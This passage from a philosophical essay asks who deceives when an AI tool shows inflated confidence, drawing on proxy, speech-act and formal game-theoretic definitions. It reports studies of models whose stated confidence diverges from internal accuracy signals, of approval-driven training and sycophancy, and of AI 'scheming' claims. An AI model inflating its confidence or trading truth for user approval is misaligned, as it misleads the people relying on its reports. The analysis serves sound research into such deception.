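Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, extends the idea from speech to action in general, such as selling a house through an estate agent or filing for bankruptcy through a law firm. On his account, a proxy action consists of two intentional acts: the principal authorises something and the proxy carries it out. Both parties must be agents, meaning individuals or groups that can form intentions and make their own decisions. The authorisation gives the proxy a power to act, and the proxy must stay within it. An owner has sold the house if the estate agent sells it on the agreed terms, but has not sold the car if the agent sells that too.

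A principal can give an agent only the powers he has himself. Someone who doesn't own a house cannot authorise an agent to sell it. Garcia-Godinez applies the same reasoning to crimes. If I order Brian to kill Scott and he does so, I have not killed Scott by proxy, because I had no right to kill that I could pass on to Brian.

It seems to follow that a confidence display rule that turns 60% into 80% is not an agent, so it cannot be anybody's proxy, and misleading the cataloguer remains the act of the designer who used it. It also seems to follow that if deceiving her is wrong, nobody can authorise anyone to do it, so nobody can deceive her by proxy, even through another person.

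### Is the display only an instrument?

Garcia-Godinez says that a dog cannot be its owner's proxy, because the owner cannot authorise it to act. The owner may have to pay for damage the dog causes, but only because he owns it. A formula with two parameters is a far less plausible agent than a dog.

A letter or a tape recording is also an instrument, but its content is fixed before anyone receives it. The display gives a confidence figure for a canvas the engineer never saw, so a defender of the proxy view could argue that the tool must contribute something of its own, as a spokesperson does when she answers reporters' questions in her own words.

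The account of conditional speech acts in *What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel, 2022) provides a better explanation. Suppose that in October 2020 someone asserted that if Joe Biden won the election, he would tackle the pandemic. Once Biden had won, she was committed to the claim that he would tackle it, although she had never asserted that outright. Similarly, a state that taxes all income at 6% is committed to demanding $3,000 from a person who earns $50,000, even if no official has looked at that person's case. The engineer's rule works the same way. By writing it, he settled what the tool would show for every canvas with an estimate of 60%, and the software only works out what his rule already implied.

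It is still unclear whose instrument the display is. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who holds that when a tool causes damage, the operator is ordinarily at fault, or the manufacturer if it made the tool badly. The operator here is the cataloguer, who can hardly be the deceiver when she is the one deceived. A rigged shop scale is a closer comparison. If a manufacturer secretly sets a scale to read heavy and sells it to an honest grocer, the manufacturer deceives both the grocer and the customers, although the grocer owns and uses the scale. In the same way, the false reading is the work of whoever set the tool to produce it, even if the auction house owns the tool and the cataloguer operates it.

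The instrument view holds when people set the confidence display by hand. It would not hold if the system were itself an agent, as some people believe a language model could be. Even then, the system could act as a proxy only if it were able to accept that role.

### Can a company authorise a deception?

Suppose the engineer's manager, acting for the company, tells him to inflate the figures. On Garcia-Godinez's account, she cannot authorise a wrongful deception, so the engineer does not deceive the cataloguer as her proxy. This seems to excuse the manager too easily, because a deception would be harder to attribute to the company the more clearly wrong it was.

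Garcia-Godinez considers a similar objection about a mafia boss who "authorises" a hitman. He replies that the boss only delegates the killing, by assigning a task within a chain of command or by coercion. He compares the supposed authorisation to a board game in which one player authorises another to buy a country, though nobody owns a country when the game is over. But his reply does not make the boss innocent. Likewise, the manager chose a false figure so that users would believe it, and she ordered the engineer to display it. Intention-based definitions of deception require that someone intentionally caused a false belief, and she can meet that condition without the engineer being her proxy.

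His own examples also include principals who mislead people through others. He blames both a property's owner and the estate agent who sells it for them when both know or ought to know that it is defective. He also counts the misinformation that Theranos, the blood-testing company, gave investors as a wrongful action that a corporation carried out through authorised agents. Taken strictly, his rule that nobody can authorise a wrong seems to exclude such cases.

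The most plausible way to reconcile them uses another part of his theory, that a principal may have authorised an act under one description but not another. If a company tells its spokesperson to announce a new policy and she does so insultingly, the announcement is the company's but the insults may not be. A company is similarly entitled to tell its engineers to make the confidence display as useful as possible. If an engineer then inflates the figures, providing the display is the company's act, but whether inflating it is depends on what the company knew and wanted. This makes sense of the Theranos example, but it also weakens the rule. A company that authorises something innocent can still be to blame for the wrong that comes with it.

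The rule also becomes circular when the designer means well. The company can authorise adjusting the figure for the cataloguer's benefit if that is permissible but not if it is wrong, so we would have to decide whether the deception was justified before we could say who carried it out and on whose behalf. Ludwig's account avoids this difficulty because it lets us say that Nixon told a falsehood through his spokesman, whatever we think of his reasons. That makes it more useful for working out who deceives.

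### A letter, a messenger and a spokesman

Suppose no software is involved. An outside expert thinks the canvas is 60% likely to be Baroque, but he wants the cataloguer to believe he is 80% sure. He could get the false figure to her in several ways.

An expert who overstates his confidence in a letter deceives the reader, and the letter is his instrument. The hand-set case resembles this, with the engineer in the expert's place. So does the reframed case, if one person chooses a badge or a scale to make an accurate 60% look higher.

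The expert could instead tell a junior clerk that he is 80% sure, and let the clerk pass this on to the cataloguer. If the clerk believes him, the clerk causes the cataloguer's false belief without deceiving her, at least on the intention-based definitions. The expert deceives them both. Software is not much like the clerk, because a formula has no beliefs, but several people around the software are in the clerk's position, such as an auction house manager who tells staff that the figure is the tool's chance of being right, or a screen designer who receives an 80% from another team and honestly puts "strong match" beside it.

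In the fitted case, a designer who believes that the optimiser's figures are accurate is also like the messenger, except that no expert behind her knows better. The cataloguer therefore has a false belief that did not start with a deceiver. A designer who has seen that the curve exaggerates is in the expert's position.

Finally, the expert could tell a spokesman the truth and instruct him to say 80% anyway. Ludwig's treatment of Nixon suggests that the lie is the expert's alone. Green and Michel, by contrast, say that an official who writes tax letters for the state of Missouri and manipulates the figures so that a taxpayer seems to owe money has lied on behalf of the state. That official made up the falsehood himself, though, whereas Nixon's spokesman only delivered one.

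Even if the spokesman did not lie, he may have deceived the listener. Ludwig's argument shows that a spokesman does not put forward the statement in his own name. But if he wants the listener to believe something he knows is false, and she comes to believe it because of what he says, he deceives her. I would therefore count both the expert and the spokesman as deceivers, just as Garcia-Godinez blames both the owner and the estate agent.

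A language model that states its confidence in its own words is the case most like the spokesman. It may write "I'm fairly certain this is Baroque" while something in its internal workings corresponds to a much lower estimate. Whether the model knows better, as the spokesman does, depends on whether it can know or intend anything. If it can't, its sentence is more like the expert's letter, except that no person wrote it.

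Even in the self-stated case, though, the cataloguer is in a different position from reporters. Reporters know that Kevin Lewis speaks for Obama, and they can allow for Obama's interest in being believed. The cataloguer probably reads the number as she would read a thermometer, without thinking that anyone is making a claim to her through it. Ludwig's requirement that the audience know about the arrangement is therefore not met. This is one reason an adjusted display may mislead more effectively than a press officer.

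### What a machine's words commit people to

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can assert anything. Green and Michel imagine a system, Traffic I, that photographs speeding cars and sends each driver a letter demanding a 50-euro fine. They say that the letter signals that the driver owes the money, because the system's makers designed it to convey that information. They doubt that Traffic I also asserts this, because the system has no mental representations, only goals like those of an automated supermarket till.

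Green and Michel contrast this with an imaginary police robot, RobotCop, which patrols a motorway, asks drivers why they were speeding, and decides between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They argue that the best explanation of such behaviour would attribute beliefs and objectives to the robot. It could then assert things as a proxy for the police department, and its designers could even build it to lie about its radar readings. They conclude only that such machines are technologically possible, and they did not know of any that had been built.

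The auction house's tool resembles Traffic I, but a machine can give a false signal without asserting anything. Green and Michel's example is a harmless frog born with the bright skin that usually marks poisonous ones. They also mention the Volkswagen cars that engineers designed to mask their exhaust emissions when they detected a test. Green and Michel don't claim that the cars lied, but the case is still a useful precedent for the hand-set display, because engineers built a machine to give a false impression of something measurable. It differs in purpose, since nobody could say that the false reading was meant to benefit the people it misled.

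Others are more willing to count what machines say as assertion. Green and Michel discuss an argument by Freiman and Miller, who ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it over a loudspeaker but not when a computer does. In both cases the message serves the same function and listeners learn the same thing from it. Critics reply that serving the same function isn't enough to make something an assertion. Some hold that certain machine utterances are instead proxy assertions, which the people who design or deploy the machine make through it.

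Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts the proxy model for simple voice assistants. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he argues that the model fails for chatbots that keep learning in use. Suppose a future version of Alexa tells its owner that the sun is shining when it is not. Amazon did not choose that sentence, could not have predicted it, and can fairly reply that the device is still learning. Yet the owner has heard what looks like an assertion, and people can normally hold a speaker to account for a false assertion. Löhr thinks we must either extend our notion of responsibility to cover such chatbots or conclude that they don't really speak. He prefers to extend the notion.

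Löhr's argument is weaker for confidence than for the weather. A developer cannot foresee whether a language model will say "I'm fairly certain" about a particular canvas, but it can detect overconfidence by collecting thousands of answers worded that way and counting how many were right. Löhr allows that Amazon becomes liable if a chatbot still makes such mistakes after it has had months to learn, because Amazon has then sold a defective product. His argument would be stronger for a model that adapts its tone to each user, since the developer's tests may not describe the version the cataloguer is using.

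### Who vouches for the 80%?

Sparrow and Flenady go further than most defenders of the proxy view. They start from the widely held position that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. To this they add the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that to assert something is to accept responsibility for justifying it if challenged. They conclude that a machine cannot assert or testify, because it cannot accept that responsibility. Its outputs justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them, which Sparrow and Flenady call vouching. They use the term "testimony gap" for the problem that a machine cannot take responsibility for its own outputs and the people around it may not be able to either.

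They take an example from Brandom, a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, a person who hears it can infer that something red is nearby, just as he could from a photocell. But he is relying on a correlation that he or somebody else has observed, not on the parrot's word.

The cataloguer could treat the 80% in the same way if experience had taught her how far to discount it, as feedback taught the participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment. But if she takes it to mean that the tool has an 80% chance of being right, somebody has to vouch for that claim, and an engineer who trusts the model's estimate can't honestly do so. With good evidence, he can honestly vouch that cataloguers who use this display classify more paintings correctly. He may think this is all he meant to promise, but labelling the number "confidence" makes the claim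 he can't defend.

If the cataloguer repeats the 80% to the insurers, she may have to answer for it herself. Sparrow and Flenady point out that "the machine said so" can serve as an excuse but does not justify the claim. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they had no way to vouch for. The cataloguer could not have checked the figure, so the insurers should complain to someone who could have.

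Someone with a less demanding account of assertion than Brandom's could reject the testimony gap. But the case against the engineer doesn't depend on that gap, because a person can deceive without asserting anything. The idea of vouching is useful mainly for identifying who should answer for the figure, and that person need not have deceived anyone.

### Animator, author and principal

The sociologist Erving Goffman argued that the word "speaker" covers several roles. The animator produces the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the person whose position they express and who is committed to them. The same person often fills all three roles, but when a newsreader reads out a statement that an adviser wrote for a minister, the newsreader is the animator, the adviser is the author and the minister is the principal.

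In an adjusted display, the interface is the animator, the person who made the adjustment rule is the author, and the company that stands behind the tool is the principal. The author's role changes most from case to case.

| Case | Animator | Author of the misleading element |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set | The screen | The engineer who wrote the rule |
| Fitted | The screen | The designer who set the goal, although the optimiser found the figures |
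| Self-stated | The language model | The model composes the words, in a manner that its trainers shaped |
| Reframed | The screen | Whoever chose the label, colour or scale |

Goffman's roles help explain why accounts of the 2022 experiment name different agents. When Vodrahalli and colleagues write that "the AI can mislead the user", they name the animator. When Stanford HAI writes that Zou and colleagues altered the predictions, it names the authors. Both sentences can be true because "mislead" can describe an effect, as when a newsreader misleads viewers by reading out a false statement in good faith.

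On the intention-based definitions, the deceiver is whoever knowingly uses a false statement to produce a belief. Deceiving is not tied to any one of Goffman's roles, and more than one person may do it. Suppose an adviser slips a false statistic into a speech and the minister reads it out, believing it. The minister is both animator and principal, and he will have to correct the record, but the adviser is the deceiver. If the minister instead knowingly gives the adviser a false statistic, and the adviser believes it and puts it in the speech, the principal is the deceiver and the author is not. In the hand-set case, at least the author is a deceiver. The principal is too if the people who speak for the company know about the rule and want users to believe the figures.

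A company's official position may not match what any one member thinks. Ludwig holds that a group is sincere in what it says through a spokesperson if its members are jointly committed to acting in accordance with it, whatever they believe individually. This suggests checking whether a company acts on the confidence figures its tool displays. Suppose the tool's developer also sells customers a guarantee that pays out whenever the tool is wrong. If the developer prices the guarantee on the assumption that answers marked 80% are right 60% of the time, it is not acting on its own displayed figure, and is insincere by Ludwig's standard.

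### Is the principal the developer or the deployer?

So far "the company behind the tool" has meant its developer, but the cataloguer's employer chose the tool and gave it to her. The phrase "designers or deployers" leaves open which of them is committed to the figure. Ludwig requires that a principal authorise the statement and that the audience know whom it comes from, which gives some guidance.

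If the auction house buys a finished product with the developer's name on it, the confidence figures are most naturally the developer's claims, and the house is more like a library that stocks a reference book. If the house puts its own name on the tool and tells staff they can rely on the figures, it has vouched for the figures. If it did so in good faith, it is both the principal for a false claim and one of the people the developer has deceived.

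If the house commissions the tool, the developer is working on its behalf. Garcia-Godinez discusses a firm subcontracted to install an AI system that later breaks data protection rules. He holds that the firm must compensate for the damage, although the client may also be liable for failing to supervise the firm. Similarly, if the house asked for a display of how likely the tool is to be right and the developer secretly inflated the figures, the developer went beyond what the house had authorised. The house could disown the figures, as Ludwig allows a principal to disown a spokesperson who departs from her instructions. It would lose that option if it learned about the adjustment and said nothing, since Ludwig suggests that a principal's silence will often count as endorsement if she knows what the spokesperson said and has had a chance to object.

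With a language model, the deployer may also be an author. Suppose the auction house sets up a general-purpose model for its staff and adds a standing instruction to sound sure of its answers, because cataloguers were ignoring good advice when it was worded hesitantly. The developer trained the model but knows nothing about the cataloguers, and it is the house's instruction that removes the hesitation. If the house knows that the new wording overstates how often the answers are right, and wants its staff to believe it, then the house is the one deceiving them.

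## Can the AI system itself be the deceiver?

When a displayed 80% misleads the cataloguer in the hand-set and fitted cases, no part of the tool quite overstated its own confidence, though it is natural to say that "the AI" did. The model computes an accurate 60% and has no access to the rule or to what the screen showed. The rule produces the false figure, but it contains no information about paintings and would also change a 60% chance of rain to 80%.

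A tool that calculates 60% confidence but displays 80% is not a deceiver on that basis alone. A car does not deceive its driver when its engine overheats and a faulty gauge shows a normal temperature. The system looks more like a deceiver if we count the optimiser that found the adjustment rule, and the records of past users that the optimiser worked from, as part of it, because that larger system has at least something like a purpose.

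The intention-based definitions require a deceiver to have beliefs and intentions, and it is controversial whether any software has them. Some AI researchers therefore leave both out of their definition of deception. Others keep them but define them entirely by behaviour.

### Deception without beliefs or goals

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive if it regularly leads people to believe falsehoods "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". This functional definition doesn't require a system to have literal beliefs or goals. Their examples include AlphaStar, a program that learned to fake attacks in the video game StarCraft II, and Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed human players into folding.

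An AI system deceives only if the false beliefs it causes are not a coincidence. Suppose one tool shows inflated confidence figures because a programmer mistyped a conversion, and another because it was trained to improve users' scores and inflated figures did so. Users of both tools end up with the same false beliefs, but only the second tool's figures are false because of what its training rewarded.

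The fitted rule systematically produces false beliefs, but the outcome it promotes is that the cataloguer gets the right answer. That outcome counts as the truth if what matters is her own judgments, because she will be right about more paintings, but it is "other than the truth" if what matters is the accuracy of what the tool displays.

Park and colleagues vary the wording of the definition slightly, but they mostly contrast telling the truth with having some other goal. That favours the stricter reading. So does ordinary usage, in which a teacher who falsely announces a test so that her pupils will learn some true facts has still deceived them about the test.

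In their 2022 method, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou applied cross-entropy loss to the user's final answer, which rewards whatever confidence figure moves the user in the right direction. If the loss applied directly to the tool's own figure, an optimiser minimising it would choose the accurate one. For a tool that is right 60% of the time, the average loss would be 0.67 for showing 60% and 0.78 for showing 80%.

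In the hand-set case, the software does not optimise anything. The goal of better decisions is the engineer's, and his rule would be the same if he had written it to sell more tools. Park and colleagues limit their subject to what they call learned deception, and without that limit it would be hard to avoid calling a rigged shop scale a deceiver. On the functional definition, there is a fair case that the fitted system deceives the cataloguer, but almost none that the hand-set rule does.

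### Belief and intention defined by behaviour

*Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors, gives a stricter definition of deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it and applies it to small games. The definition uses a structural causal game, a diagram in which arrows connect chance events, the players' decisions and their pay-offs.

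In one of these games, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this choice decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gains 2 points if the opponent does not attack, plus 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat.

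The definitions then work as follows:

- An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. The opponent leaves a weak signaller alone, as it would a strong one, and would have attacked had it seen the weakness. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.
- An agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, it would be content to act differently. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and collect 3 points instead of 2. It therefore defends in order to prevent an attack.
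- An agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the agent does not believe it.

The auction house's tool fits this framework quite well. Of 100 canvases for which the model gives a 60% chance of Baroque and the cataloguer leans towards Romantic, 60 are Baroque if the estimate is calibrated for these canvases. If the screen shows 80%, she switches to Baroque every time and gets 60 right. If it shows 60%, she keeps Romantic every time and gets 40 right. A player who scored a point for each of her right answers would therefore show 80%.

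She believes, in the required sense, that the tool is right 80% of the time, because she acts as though she had observed this and would have kept her first answer if she had known the rate was 60%. A colleague who follows any recommendation above 50% would not believe it in this sense, since she would act the same way at 60% as at 80%. The colleague might still repeat the 80% figure to the insurers. To capture her false belief, the game would have to include the valuation as one of her decisions.

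Unlike the traditional definition, the formal one requires the player to intend the cataloguer's decision but not her false belief, which can be a side effect. The designer's defence that the false beliefs were only a by-product would therefore not help a system judged by this definition. The system also need not know that the claim is false. As with Carson's definition, it is enough that the system doesn't believe the claim, a condition easily met by software that represents nothing about its own reliability. One drawback is that the definition can also count an accurate display as deceptive, if the display exists to influence the cataloguer and she misreads it.

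*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the account of intention so that an agent can intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others. This gives an odd result in individual cases. In one example, a robot surgeon operates on a patient who would certainly die without surgery. If the patient dies, the robot caused the death but did not intend it, because it still prefers to operate even though death is certain without surgery. If the patient survives, the robot did intend that, because it would not have wanted to operate on a patient who was sure to survive anyway.

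Suppose the cataloguer were guaranteed to switch on the 60 Baroque canvases even if the display showed an accurate 60%. The accurate display would then lead to 100 right answers and the player would use it, so the player intends those switches. If she were instead guaranteed to switch on the 40 Romantic canvases, the accurate display would lead to no right answers, so the player does not intend those switches. On this reading, the definition implies that the display deceives her only on the canvases where she ends up right, although she holds the same false belief throughout.

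This seems to be a flaw in how the definition divides the cases. The player cannot tell the 60 canvases from the 40, so it chooses one display for all of them. If we treat all 100 as a single circumstance, guaranteeing the switch on every canvas makes the accurate display as good as the inflated one, since each gives 60 right answers. The player then intends the switch and deceives her on every canvas.

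### Would the system adapt?

So far, an imaginary player has been choosing the display. Sahbane and colleagues take their account of what can be a player from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right will learn to go left if someone moves the cheese. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe got wider.

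Kenton and colleagues also discuss a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only when it is considered together with the process that created it. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a trained program as an agent once its training has ended.

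To apply this test to confidence displays, suppose cataloguers learn to discount the figures, as participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment did, and start reading 80% as 60%.

| What counts as "the system" | What happens when users discount the figures | Is it an agent on this test? |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen rule | It still turns 60% into 80% | No |
| A frozen rule and the engineer who wrote it | The engineer, if he finds out, writes a new rule | Yes, but the system now includes a person |
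| A fitted rule, its optimiser and its data | A new fit on new data finds higher figures | Yes, if somebody runs the fit again |
| A rule that refits itself to users' results | The figures rise without anyone stepping in | Yes |
| A language model whose training has ended | Its general manner stays the same, but it may respond to what it reads in a conversation | Unclear |
| A language model and its training | Further training rewards different wording | Yes |

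The frozen rule also fails the intention test, because it would show 80% even if the cataloguer were certain to choose Baroque. It can't be a player in the game, so it can't be a deceiver in the formal sense, even if it misleads many people.

The optimiser may count as an agent even though, in the 2022 method, it worked from recorded responses and never dealt with a live user. Kenton and colleagues examine a similar arrangement in content recommendation. One of them, Tom Everitt, had earlier proposed with others that a recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to manipulate people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the user model is built from past user data, as is common, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the model and therefore the recommendations. Their analysis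 suggests that such a system may still be influencing people in a goal-directed way. The 2022 fitting procedure has the same structure, since different responses from the participants would have produced different values of α and β.

The rule that refits itself is the strongest candidate for a machine that deceives in the formal sense. Suppose it starts with α = 1 and β = 1, and users learn to undo this by subtracting 1 from the displayed log-odds. If a refit raises β to 2, the screen shows 92%, which these users read as 80%, and they start switching again. The refit has offset the users' correction, although nobody chose this. The designer may have found the figures accurate at launch and may honestly believe that they still are. She would not be a deceiver on the intention-based definitions, but the refitting system would be one on the formal definition.

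A developer could try to prevent this. Sahbane and colleagues used toy games to compare two ways of training an agent that doesn't deceive. Their path-specific method removes the agent's influence on the other player's decision during training, so the agent has no incentive to mislead. In a game where the agent could score only by influencing the other player, it learned nothing useful. An adjusted display is in much the same position, because its whole purpose is to influence the cataloguer. The other method, shielding, falls back on an honest policy whenever a check finds the new policy deceptive. With shielding, the agent learned the best honest policy in both games. For a refitting display, this could mean testing whether each new rule is calibrated before it goes live. However, the check could cover every possible situation in these small games, which would rarely be feasible in practice.

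It takes little to be an agent in this sense. Kenton and colleagues note that other writers mean something much more demanding by the term, including self-awareness and planning. A refitting rule has neither. Meeting the formal definition therefore shows that the system behaves as a deceiver would, but gives us little reason to blame it.

### What a language model computes and what it states

When a language model states its own confidence, a false figure comes from the model, not from a separate rule. A spokesman who passes on a figure he knows to be false does so on purpose. Whether the model is comparable to him depends partly on whether it has a better estimate than the one it gives.

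Researchers look for such an estimate with probes, which are simple formulas trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, probed three families of small open-weight models. They asked each question up to 50 times to measure how often the model answered correctly, then trained a probe to predict this rate. In one model, the probe's predictions correlated with the success rate at 0.80, even though the prompt did not mention confidence. The model's stated confidence had its own direction in the activations, almost at right angles to the direction for accuracy, so knowing one gave very little information about the other.

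Miao and Ungar could also change the stated confidence directly. By adding a fixed pattern to the activations, they moved one model's average stated confidence on mathematics questions from 23% to 99%. The strength of this pattern works much like β in the 2022 rule. An engineer who increased it to make users follow the advice would be in the same position as one who wrote the rule by hand. Miao and Ungar instead read the model's internal accuracy signal and steered the stated confidence to match it, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

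Other studies find similar gaps. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes recovered a well-calibrated signal from a forecasting model whose stated probabilities were overconfident. It calls the overconfidence a failure of "self-report" more than of self-knowledge. Goodfire's AI research platform ran the experiments with human feedback. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) examines models that continue reasoning after an error in their working. The error was detectable in their activations, but their stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible.

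These results do not show that the models were hiding anything. Researchers train a probe on known right and wrong answers, and it may pick up a pattern that the model never uses. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* itself warns that reading an internal state successfully is different from predicting behaviour. Under the formal definition of belief, information that does not affect what a model does is not a belief.

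Models seem to use some of their internal confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models multiple-choice questions and then offered them the option to abstain. The models tended to abstain when their earlier confidence was low. In one model, Google's Gemma 3, strengthening the activation pattern associated with confidence made the model abstain less often, and weakening it made the model abstain more often. The researchers concluded that stated confidence and the probability a model assigns to its answer both imperfectly reflect a richer internal state.

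Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examines what a model's stated confidence reflects. A model answered a question, rated its confidence, and later decided whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran compared the rating with a calibrated version of the probability the model had given its chosen option, which is close to what a conventional tool would use as the model's estimate.

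He then measured how well each figure separated right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, the calibrated probability was higher for the right one 62% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and question set. For the stated confidence on a labelled scale, the range was 53% to 65%, where 50% is chance. But the stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer. After Kumaran removed what it shared with the calibrated probability, the remainder still predicted that decision but had almost no relationship to correctness.

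This weakens the comparison with a lying spokesman. Someone who says he is 80% sure but acts as though he were 60% sure is probably insincere. The models Kumaran tested tended to act in line with the confidence they stated. By Ludwig's standard for groups, their statements look more sincere than the engineer's 80%. But the stated confidence was a poor guide to whether the answer was right, even though the models contained better information about that.

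### Training that rewards approval

Developers can change how language models express confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes calibration training for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. The model's average stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 52 percentage points before training and by less than 5 afterwards. The training mainly changed how the late stages of the model turned its internal state into a stated figure, rather than simply lowering confidence across the board.

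Other training may have the opposite effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters tend to prefer fluent, confident answers and mark down admissions of uncertainty, so models learn to assert things by default. This argument is based on incentives rather than an experiment, but other evidence is consistent with it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and others in which raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes led models to agree with users at the expense of truth.

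*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures how training for users' immediate satisfaction changes a model's claims. It compares what the model had observed (something positive, something negative or nothing conclusive) with what the model then told the user. The association between the two fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after training, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The model's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it had become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them.

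The functional definition applies more clearly to a system trained for approval than to a display fitted for users' accuracy. Approval is clearly not the same as truth, and confident wording that earns it regularly gives users false beliefs. If the cataloguer's language model writes "I'm fairly certain this is Baroque" because raters liked that tone, Park and colleagues would have good grounds for calling it deceptive. They count sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the facts, as a form of deception for similar reasons.

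But Park and colleagues' definition may include too much. Miao and Ungar found that stated confidence was already detached from accuracy in models that had not yet had this kind of training. Such models learn by predicting human text, which often contains confident mistakes. Park and colleagues count such imitation as deception because the system is imitating text instead of seeking the truth. Since no language model learns from truth alone, almost any systematic error could count as deception on this basis. The definition is more useful when researchers can show that changing the rewarded outcome changes the error, as *Machine Bullshit* does by comparing a model before and after training.

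The formal definition is harder to apply. A language model together with its training passes the test for agency, since different raters would have produced a different manner. But that system includes the developers and raters as well as the machine. The trained model might qualify by itself if it adapts within a conversation. Kumaran and colleagues also told models to answer only when their confidence exceeded a given threshold, and the models adjusted their behaviour as the threshold changed. This shows that the models respond to instructions, but not that they respond to an answer's effect on the reader.

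A more direct test would compare the model's wording under two conditions. In the first, the researcher would tell the model that the cataloguer ignores any advice worded less strongly than "almost certain". In the second, the researcher would tell it that the cataloguer will follow the advice however it is worded. A model that exaggerated in the first condition and gave an accurate estimate in the second would satisfy the formal account of intention, because it would stop exaggerating once the outcome was guaranteed. If it exaggerated equally in both, the confident wording would look more like a habit.

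### Scepticism about machine intentions

Even a model that passed this test might not intend anything in the way a person does. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute warn against inferring motives too quickly from behaviour. They criticise research claiming that AI systems "scheme", that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes.

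The ape researchers reported remarkable feats, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who hoped to have conversations with a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded Nim's sessions and analysed them statistically. He found the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of sixteen signs begging for an orange, with no grammatical structure. A simpler explanation was that he had learned to keep signing until he got a treat.

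Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. They argue that it often relies on anecdotes and lacks proper control conditions and a clear theory of what would count as evidence. They also object to describing results in terms of what a model wants, knows or pretends. For example, Park and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 tricked a TaskRabbit worker into solving a visual puzzle for it by pretending to be a person with impaired vision. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. Because OpenAI did not publish the prompts and transcript, outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also hinted that the model should lie.

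The experiments on stated confidence are less vulnerable to some of these objections because they use large sets of questions with known answers and compare several measures of confidence on the same questions. Kumaran also designed further analyses to separate his explanation from a simpler one, in which stated confidence reflects only the evidence for the answer and the model abstains when it falls below a threshold. But the criticism of psychological language still applies. When researchers write that a model "knows" it is probably wrong, they usually mean that a probe can predict its errors from its activations. By that standard, a car with a faulty gauge would also "know" that its engine is overheating, because a mechanic could measure the temperature.

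Park and colleagues use functionalism to defend talk of machine beliefs and goals. On this view, a state counts as a belief because of its role in a system, not because of what the system is made of. Some functionalists hold that we have reason to attribute beliefs and goals to something if we need them to explain its behaviour. Others also require internal representations with the right features. Either way, we have no reason to attribute beliefs to the rule that turns 60% into 80%, because its formula already predicts everything it does. We have no such formula for a language model, and attributing goals to it might help explain its behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this approach can be reasonable, but want simpler explanations ruled out first.

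Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, takes a position between these two, arguing that language models represent intentional communication only in a narrow sense. When a model continues a text, it can infer what sort of person probably wrote it, including that person's beliefs and goals, which shapes what it writes next. On this account, a model that writes "I'm fairly certain this is Baroque" may be producing what a confident art expert would write, without having any aim of its own toward the cataloguer.

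Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point when they compare models to actors. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not shown that he is violent. Park and colleagues reply that the role-playing view changes little, since a model that adopts deceptive roles can still cause harm. That is a good reason for developers to test for misleading confidence, whatever they think about machine minds. It is a weaker reason to call the model a deceiver, because an actor deceives nobody as long as the audience knows it is watching a play. The cataloguer doesn't know that the model is playing a role. She takes its "fairly certain" as a report on how reliable the answer is, and people decided to present it to her that way.

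## Can an interface deceive when nobody meant it to?

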